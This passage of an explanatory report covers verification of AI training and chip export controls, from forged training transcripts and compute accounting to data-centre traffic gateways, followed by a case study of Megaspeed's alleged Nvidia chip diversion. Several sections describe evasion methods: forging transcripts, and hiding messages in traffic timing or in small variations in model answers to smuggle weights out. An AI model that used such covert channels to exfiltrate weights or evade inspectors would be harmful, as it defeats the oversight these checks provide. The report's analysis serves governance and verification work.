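Large runs are easier to catch because they involve more of the owner's chips. DeepSeek-V3 would fall between the second and third rows. Shavit estimated that monitoring runs of 10^25 operations worldwide would take about 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. The system would be of little use against small models, or large ones that developers learn to train with less computing.

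#### Forged transcripts

The main unsolved problem is forgery. Repeating the same training run gives slightly different results because of noise in the hardware, so the inspector has to accept an approximate match. That tolerance makes forgery easier, and researchers have already fooled earlier versions of the method. A government with a strong reason to cheat might use more compute on a convincing forgery than it used on the real run.

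Some tricks have simple remedies. A developer could pass off one long run as several short ones, each starting where the last ended. To prevent this, the rules could require every run to begin with random weights from a published seed. They could also require the developer to record a hash of its data and settings before training starts, when it can't yet know which weights the chips will capture. Hashing the data in advance is harder with reinforcement learning, because much of the data is generated during training.

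Shavit presented the system as a design with open problems, and the 2025 report *Verifying International Agreements on AI* still counted detecting forged code and data among them. Chips would also need new software for the first step. Companies that use the same chips for other work, such as climate modelling, would need an exemption, because nobody had a dependable way to tell such work from AI training.

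### Accounting for every chip-hour

A genuine transcript shows that a developer trained the model it declared but doesn't rule out that it trained others. To check for undeclared training runs, an inspector can use what Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting. The developer lists everything its chips did, the inspector confirms the list, and the two check whether enough chip-hours are unaccounted for to allow a forbidden run.

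Suppose the company with 8.64 million chip-hours declares one job of 5.6 million and another of 2.5 million. About half a million hours remain, far too few to train a second DeepSeek-V3. But the larger job might have repeated V3's training at half the speed, about 165 trillion operations a second per chip. A competent team could have finished that job in 2.8 million hours and used the other 2.8 million to train a secret model of the same size. The inspector therefore needs to know how fast each job should have run and treat poor efficiency as a warning sign.

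*Verifying International Agreements on AI* divides the problem in a similar way. Inspectors have to confirm that the declared work is what the developer says it is, that known data centres did nothing else, and that no hidden data centres exist. The report proposes six layers of checks, each of which could in principle cover the whole problem if fully developed.

| Layer | How it would work | State in 2025 |
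|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The chip keeps a protected log of its own work | Some versions were common, but not secure enough against a state |
| Network taps | Devices copy the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | Proposed; the strongest versions need new hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors | Inspectors repeat part of the work and compare the declared total with physical measurements | Proposed; the analysis was unsolved |
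| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | Ready to use |
| Interviews | Inspectors compare employees' accounts | Ready to use |
| National intelligence | States spy on one another | Already in use |

The three technical layers would be the most precise, but according to the report, a determined state could probably get around them until much more research is done. The other three need almost no new technology, but they are not fully independent of each other, since a small, loyal team would defeat both whistleblower programmes and interviews.

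### Recording a data centre's traffic

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., June 2026) describes in detail a network tap for the edge of data centres that answer customers' requests. Every cable to the outside world would pass through a gateway that hashes the traffic and sends only the hashes to the inspector. The developer would keep the traffic.

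Later, the inspector would pick some hashes, and the developer would send the matching requests and answers to a secure facility. The facility would run the model again and check that it produced the same traffic with the same hashes. If the developer had misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks would have a 96 per cent chance of exposing it. For a data centre with 100,000 chips, storing a year of traffic would cost at most about €22.5 million, less than 1 per cent of the cost of the data centre.

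The gateway is meant to make the results of secret work very hard to get out of the building, though it wouldn't stop the developer from doing that work inside. A developer could still hide messages in the exact timing of the traffic or in small variations in a model's answers. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that hidden messages in the answers of 200,000 busy chips could carry 40 million bits a second, enough to smuggle out a large model in under three days. They suggest closing this gap by making models give exactly the same answer every time, which some developers can already do on identical hardware. The design also assumes that the building has no other way to communicate, so somebody still has to watch the building.

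Nobody had built the gateway when the paper appeared, though its parts exist, including optical splitters and network cards that stock exchanges use to record trades. The researchers had tested their design only in a software simulation that handled about 39 million bits a second, while a single cable at the edge of a data centre typically carries 100 billion.

Scher and Thiergart favour a cruder method that limits traffic instead of recording it. Inspectors would divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. Each group could still run a finished model and send out text, but the groups couldn't exchange data fast enough to train a large model together efficiently. Inspectors would need access to the building but not to anybody's code. The limit would have to be very tight because developers keep finding ways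 to train over slower connections.

### Proving a claim without revealing the model

Developers are reluctant to hand over transcripts because the files contain the weights and training data, which a rival could copy. A developer can instead prove a single fact about its transcript. Suppose the company with 4,000 chips wants to show a regulator that it used fewer than 10^25 operations. It first gives the regulator hashes of its transcript, so that it can't change the files later. The two sides then agree on a program that reruns random stretches of the training and adds up the operations. The company loads its files into a sealed computer, which confirms that they match the hashes, runs the program and releases only a yes or no.

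The same procedure works for testing a model's abilities. The developer supplies the model, the evaluator supplies secret questions, and neither sees the other's files. If the developer must also use hashes to show that the tested model is the one it sells, it can't substitute a weaker one.

A hash can reveal a short message, because an inspector can guess the message and check whether its hash matches. If each hash in the traffic system covered a single token, the inspector could hash all 200,000 or so tokens that a model might produce and use the results to read the customers' answers. Cankaya and colleagues recommend that each hash cover at least ten tokens, which would make guessing impractical.

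The whole check then depends on whether the sealed computer can be trusted. The UN Scientific Advisory Board thinks the confidential computing in recent chips can support some of these checks now. But it is probably not secure against every state, since a government with the chip in its own laboratory can try to extract the secret key. Both sides also have to trust the chip's designer. A company and its regulator may well do so, but China is unlikely to rely on an Nvidia chip to check American claims, and the United States is unlikely to accept one from Huawei.

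Rival states could jointly build and guard a neutral data centre, where they could repeat parts of a training run without either side taking the files home. They would still need to agree on the hardware inside. The traffic gateway avoids the need for such an agreement in the recording step, because each side can watch what the other's equipment sends, but the later check still needs a secure facility. Purely mathematical proofs would remove the need to trust any computer, but they were far too slow for large training runs when Shavit wrote in 2023.

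Experts disagree widely about how soon hardware could support checks between rival states. The board reports estimates ranging from two years, at a cost of tens of millions of dollars, to never.

Developers could follow Shavit's suggestion and publish a hash of each large training transcript when the run ends, without waiting for that hardware. This would take almost no effort and would commit them to one account of the run that an inspector could test years later. It would not show that they had trained no other model.

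## Megaspeed: the checks applied to one company

Megaspeed is a Singapore cloud provider that ordered billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia hardware within about two years of entering the business. The US government has investigated it since 2024 on suspicion of helping restricted chips reach China. On 8 December 2026, the Justice Department publicly alleged for the first time that people had smuggled servers to China on Megaspeed's behalf. The company denies wrongdoing, and no court has ruled on the allegation.

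### From games to AI chips

Megaspeed began in 2015 as 7Road International, part of a Chinese video-game group. It took the name Megaspeed International in March 2023, according to business filings that Reuters summarises in AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026). Swiftdata, a Singapore company founded in October 2023, now owns all of Megaspeed. Both companies list the same two officers, a director and a company secretary, who are Singapore citizens. Swiftdata has the same address as the secretary.

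A chip seller that looked up Megaspeed would therefore have found a Singapore company with a Singapore parent and Singaporean officers. None of this shows who owns Swiftdata. The shared address means little, because small firms often register at their company secretary's address.

BIS published its headquarters test in the month that Swiftdata was founded. Under the test, sellers need a licence to supply advanced chips to a company with a Chinese ultimate parent. It came into force in mid-November, and Megaspeed's new director took up his post within two weeks of 31 October. This timing gave a chip seller good reason to ask who had bought Megaspeed, at what price and with whose money, although a games group that simply wanted to sell a side business would leave the same entries in the register.

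It is also unclear how long Alice Huang, a Chinese businesswoman, ran Megaspeed. Media reports cited by Reuters said she stepped down as managing director in late 2023, after eight months. But US officials interviewed her as chief executive in June 2025, and Megaspeed says she left that August. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, reportedly told a White House official in 2026 that she was "not as important" at Megaspeed as she claimed. The interview is the best evidence that she still had a leading role in 2025, because the officials dealt with her in person and Nvidia had an interest in playing down her role. A seller could not have learned from the list of officers that she was at the company.

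### Who paid for the hardware

Megaspeed's assets grew from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in 2024, and its revenue from nothing to $294 million. Yet its cash-flow statement showed only $10 million from financing in 2023 and less than $1 million spent on investment in 2024. Somebody else must have financed most of that growth, probably customers who paid in advance or suppliers who waited for payment.

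Megaspeed's internal records point to its customers. Reuters reviewed 110 contract approvals from 2024 and 2025, worth $13.3 billion in total, and described them in AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026), whose headline uses Singapore dollars. According to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026), the total includes deposits, loans, amendments, overlapping entries and about $300 million in agreements between Megaspeed's own companies in Singapore and Malaysia, so it does not measure sales. Reuters could not establish which deals went through.

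Many of the largest entries involve Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba. In March 2025 Megaspeed recorded refundable deposits from Apex of $2.12 billion for 615 computing systems and $1.52 billion for another 440, though one of the two Reuters accounts calls the second sum an order. Both sums come to about $3.45 million per system. Four months later, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, ordered 249 units of Nvidia's GB300 for $804 million, plus $136 million of extra components, for a total of about $3.8 million per unit. The systems may not have been the same model, but Apex's money would have covered most of the price of the machines it was going to rent.

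Such a deposit doesn't make Alibaba the owner of Megaspeed, so a seller who looked only at shareholders would have missed the company that put up most of the money.

The table groups the largest hardware orders that Reuters listed. Its chip counts are based on the usual eight per server and 72 per GB300 unit.

| Nvidia model | Units ordered | Listed price | Approximate number of chips |
|---|---|---|---|
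| H100 | 3,450 servers | $843 million | 27,600 |
| H200 | 3,066 servers | $746 million | 24,500 |
| GB300 | 249 racks | $804 million | 17,900 |
| H800 | 166 servers | $42 million | 1,300 |

Most of these orders went to Aivres Systems, a Californian server maker with ownership ties to Inspur, a Chinese company that the United States blacklisted in 2023. One order was for 2,248 H200 servers, and a $445 million agreement with Apex covers the same number of "computing modules". Megaspeed seems to have bought the servers to fill that agreement, so it could have told a seller who they were for.

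The H800 order is odd because that chip is a version for the Chinese market, and a company in Singapore could buy the faster H100. Megaspeed also paid slightly more per server for the H800. The seller should have asked why Megaspeed wanted it, though there may be an innocent explanation, such as a customer whose software was written for the H800.

### The inspection of June 2025

The *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice on Megaspeed* (2026) gives the US government's account. The Commerce Department noticed suspicious activity and opened an investigation in 2024. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents visited the company with Singaporean law enforcement officers and interviewed Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal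 investigation.

The statement leaves out what the agents found. Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections (CNA, *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections*, 2026) and has claimed that the inspectors found no violation. That could be true even if the government's suspicions are right, since the agents may have seen only some of the hardware. They may also have seen chips running for a Chinese customer, which would not normally have been a violation in June 2025.

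Commerce had been suspicious for at least five months before the visit, so the criminal investigation doesn't show that the visit went badly either. The two departments published their account in November 2026, when insiders were accusing Commerce's leaders of holding back chip-smuggling cases, and they used it to praise the department's "excellent work". The dates in the account are probably right, because Nvidia and Singapore could contradict them.

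If the agents had matched every serial number in a Malaysian data centre to Megaspeed's purchase records, they would have known that the chips had not gone to China by that day. But the servers would have looked the same whoever was using them, so to identify the user, the agents would have had to follow a chain of contracts. Speedmatrix bought the hardware, Megaspeed's Singapore and Malaysian companies had cloud-service agreements with each other, Apex rented computing from Megaspeed, and Apex's parent or its customers may have used it.

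The contracts name Apex but not the engineers who logged in or the company they worked for. Reuters had 110 records but couldn't identify the end users or tell whether Chinese firms had used the chips remotely. An inspector would also have needed the login records, to compare with Apex's account of what it was running.

Singapore's police said in October 2025 that they were conducting their own investigation into Megaspeed for suspected breaches of domestic law. Ng (2026), in *What is Megaspeed and why are firms like it suspected of smuggling*, reports that the case concerns suspected false declarations linked to server purchases. Singapore says it does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls but does act against fraud. A signed statement about the end user is therefore useful there even if the seller can't verify it, because a buyer who lies in one may be committing a crime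 under local law.

### The chips that arrived after the ban

Nvidia says it banned all sales and shipments to Megaspeed in June 2025 and has since sent only parts and replacement components, with the Commerce Department's permission. But Bloomberg found Malaysian trade records showing that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 GB300 chips, worth about $787 million, in November 2025 (Stanciuc 2026, *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*).

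Megaspeed's internal records suggest where these chips came from. Speedmatrix placed its order with Aivres for 249 GB300 racks in July, the month after the ban. At 72 chips per rack, the order comes to

249 × 72 = 17,928 chips, at $804 million ÷ 17,928 ≈ $44,850 each.

The 17,544 chips in the trade records cost $787 million, or about $44,860 each. The November imports and the July order have almost identical prices per chip, and their quantities differ by about five racks, so the imports were probably most of the order.

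Based on the same records, the racks were probably meant for Alibaba's subsidiary. The Apex deals include a $1.1 billion supplementary agreement for 44,820 petaflops of computing, due by the end of February 2026. (A petaflop is a million billion operations a second.) Divided among 249 racks, that is exactly 180 petaflops each, Nvidia's figure for a GB300 rack doing 16-bit arithmetic.

This reconstruction is inferred from matching numbers, and Reuters could not confirm that the order was delivered. If it is right, it helps Megaspeed's case in one respect, because the chips went to Malaysia, where the company said it was building data centres, rather than straight to China. They could have left later, since an import record covers only the day of arrival. The reconstruction reflects less well on Nvidia, because its newest chips would have reached a banned customer within five months.

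A "no sell" list stops Nvidia's own sales but not a server maker's, unless Nvidia also checks whom the server maker supplies. Old stock is an unlikely explanation, because the first customers received GB300 systems only in mid-2025. Nvidia could have asked Aivres to name the end user of each rack before shipping the chips. In December 2026, Nvidia said it had no plans to supply Aivres and was still finishing its checks on the company.

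### Nvidia as its own customer's inspector

Nvidia had also been counting Megaspeed's chips. In mid-November 2025 it told Bloomberg that its inventory checks had found everything where it should be. But Nvidia had given US officials a count of the chips sold to Megaspeed through hardware partners, and Bloomberg found that this count was 50,000 short. In December Nvidia said it had visited more warehouses and found the missing hardware there. It did not say how many chips it had found.

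An inventory can show that a chip is missing only if the chip is on the list of what should be there. If Nvidia used its short count as that list, it could have found every chip on it without learning anything about the other 50,000. The orders in the table total about 71,000 chips. If Megaspeed had received all of them and 50,000 were missing from the list, finding every listed chip would have accounted for only about three in ten.

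Finding the missing chips in warehouses would also show only that they hadn't been smuggled yet. Stored chips earn nothing while they lose value, and they are much easier to move than chips in working racks. But Megaspeed may simply have been waiting for space and electricity. In May 2025 it had signed an $897 million agreement for 96 megawatts of data-centre capacity in Malaysia, enough for very roughly 50,000 to 70,000 chips. An inspector who finds chips in storage should ask when the data centre will be ready, then come back on that date.

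Nvidia told Washington that it had visited eight data-centre operators. Two of them said they had no Megaspeed hardware, and Nvidia declined to comment when Bloomberg asked about this. The operators may not have known whose machines a tenant had installed, or the hardware may have moved since the visit. Nvidia may also have been mistaken about which operators it had visited. An official with the list could have cleared up most of this by phoning all eight.

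A seller has some advantages as an inspector. Nvidia knows its chips' serial numbers, can tell real chips from fakes, and could threaten to withhold the next generation. BIS, with one export control officer for Southeast Asia and Australia, would have struggled to visit eight sites quickly. But Nvidia also has an incentive to avoid finding violations, because it would then have to give up a very large customer and explain its earlier sales. It would also create evidence of its own knowledge, which matters because exporters are criminally liable only for wilful violations.

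Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data center company that split from a Chinese gaming firm in 2023, bought about $2 billion worth of Nvidia chips, according to the New York Times. The newspaper reported in October 2025 that US officials were investigating whether the company had helped Chinese customers evade export controls. Nvidia said it had found no evidence that chips were diverted, and Megaspeed said it complied with the law.

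Nvidia would have had a conflict of interest even without any relationship, because it had profited from selling the chips it counted. Its different explanations for dropping Megaspeed don't inspire confidence either. In November 2025 it told Bloomberg that it had asked the US government whether it needed to cut Megaspeed off and that the answer was no. Its spokesman now dates the ban to June 2025, as the government does. Teter reportedly told the White House official that Nvidia had stopped doing business with Megaspeed because of the bad publicity around Alice Huang. All three statements could be true, but none mentions evidence of diversion, and a ban imposed for other reasons would reveal little about Nvidia's inspections. In November 2026 Megaspeed was still an official Nvidia Cloud Partner.

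Megaspeed has hired an American law firm to conduct what it calls a "comprehensive census" of its chips and to verify its compliance. This check has a similar weakness, since Megaspeed is paying the firm and can probably decide what to publish. The census would be more useful if the firm gave BIS every chip's serial number and location, and if BIS compared them with customs data and the server makers' sales records. BIS could then test a random sample without relying on Megaspeed's list or Nvidia's.

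### The blacklisting of November 2026

BIS put Megaspeed on the Entity List on 23 November 2026. According to Revell's *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal* (2026), the listing bars the company from US-made semiconductors. The rule names seven companies, including Swiftdata, Speedmatrix and Apex, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026). Exporters can still apply for a licence to supply these companies, but BIS will presume it should refuse.

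BIS said it listed the seven companies because of a "significant risk" that they were helping to divert advanced chips or would do so in future. The rule contains no finding that diversion occurred. A risk is enough for a listing, so the decision adds little to the evidence about what Megaspeed did.

With the Affiliates Rule suspended, BIS itself had to find and name each company. It added "7Road International" as another name for the Singapore and Thai companies, so an exporter who searches for the old name will find them.

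*Alibaba disputes US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary over chip rerouting risks* (Liang, 2026) reports that Alibaba called the listing of Apex "erroneous", denied any diversion and said it would "seek all legal avenues". Apex was fairly easy to connect with its parent because its registered address is in a building leased by Alibaba and Lazada, Alibaba's shopping subsidiary.

The listing came 17 months after the on-site check and a year after the GB300 chips arrived. It stops further purchases but leaves Megaspeed with the hardware it already has.

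### The charges of December 2026

In March 2026, the U.S. Department of Justice announced the Supermicro case, accusing Yih-Shyan Liaw, Ruei-Tsang Chang and Ting-Wei Sun of secretly diverting billions of dollars' worth of servers to China (*Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*). On 8 December, prosecutors added a fourth man, Shuwei Shao, and connected the case to Megaspeed, alleging that the conspirators acted partly "on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers" (U.S. Department of Justice, *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology*, 2026).

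*3 charged by federal prosecutors for allegedly diverting servers containing Nvidia tech* (ABC News, via 102.5 The Bone, 2026) reports that Shao, a Chinese citizen, allegedly worked with Megaspeed to finance the purchase of servers. Prosecutors say he ordered them through his own companies to hide that they were for Megaspeed and for Chinese buyers, including a technology conglomerate linked to China's armed forces. According to the Justice Department, one of his companies develops components for Chinese missile and radar systems.

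The indictment cites private messages from October 2025 in which Liaw allegedly sent Shao a screenshot of an article about Megaspeed and banned chips, and Shao replied with a sobbing emoji. The exchange suggests that both men knew of the suspicions by then, but it proves little by itself, because an innocent business partner might also be upset by such an article. The indictment also refers to an "Owner-1", whom ABC's sources identify as Alice Huang. If prosecutors prove that she owned Megaspeed, a seller relying on the register would have been wrong about the company's beneficial owner as well as its management.

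Liaw is in custody awaiting trial, while Shao and Chang are at large. Sun pleaded guilty in October. His plea makes it more likely that the scheme existed, but it came before prosecutors publicly named Megaspeed. Nvidia says it is cooperating with the authorities. The new charges came a week after Jensen Huang denied to House investigators that he knew of any diversion by Megaspeed.

The alleged conspiracy included the stand-in servers meant to fool US inspectors, according to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026). The published accounts don't place any of the stand-ins at Megaspeed's own sites. But if Shao ordered servers for Megaspeed through other companies, those servers might never have appeared on a list of Megaspeed's purchases, and Nvidia or BIS could have accounted for everything on the list and still missed them.

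### Chips moved to China and chips rented to Chinese firms

The criminal indictment concerns Supermicro servers that allegedly went to China, but the largest deals in the internal contracts concern Aivres servers and data centres in Southeast Asia. The records don't show any hardware reaching China.

| | Chips moved to China | Computing rented to Chinese firms |
|---|---|---|
| Legal position before 19 November 2026 | Required a licence | Widely treated as lawful |
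| Public evidence about Megaspeed | Allegations in an indictment | Contracts and deposits naming Alibaba's subsidiary |
| What a count of the chips can show | Whether any are missing, if the list is complete | Nothing |
| What would settle the matter | Serial numbers of servers found in China | Login records and the customer's own records |

The Alibaba contracts predate the remote-access rule of November 2026, so it would be unfair to treat them as proof of smuggling. The supplementary agreement covers 44,820 petaflops, which at 16 bits per operation is about 717 million TPP, some sixty times the new threshold. Megaspeed would need a licence to provide that much computing power to Alibaba today, but it would not have needed one when it made the agreement.

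The original sale of the chips may still have been unlawful. If Megaspeed secretly had a Chinese ultimate parent after November 2023, its suppliers needed licences whatever it did with the hardware. The 2023 rules were also meant to curb shipments of chips that others bought on a Chinese company's behalf. The deposits and matching orders suggest that Megaspeed bought some of its machines specifically for Alibaba, and a prosecutor might argue that this came close to buying them on Alibaba's behalf. Megaspeed could answer that it kept the machines and sold only time on them, as any cloud provider does. Reuters could not establish whether anyone had obtained any licences the sales may have required.

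The smuggling allegation should be easier to test. Supermicro and Nvidia can provide the serial numbers of the chips in the servers that Shao's companies ordered. If prosecutors can show that some of those servers were in China and that Megaspeed paid for them, the number of other chips inspectors found in Malaysia will matter very little.
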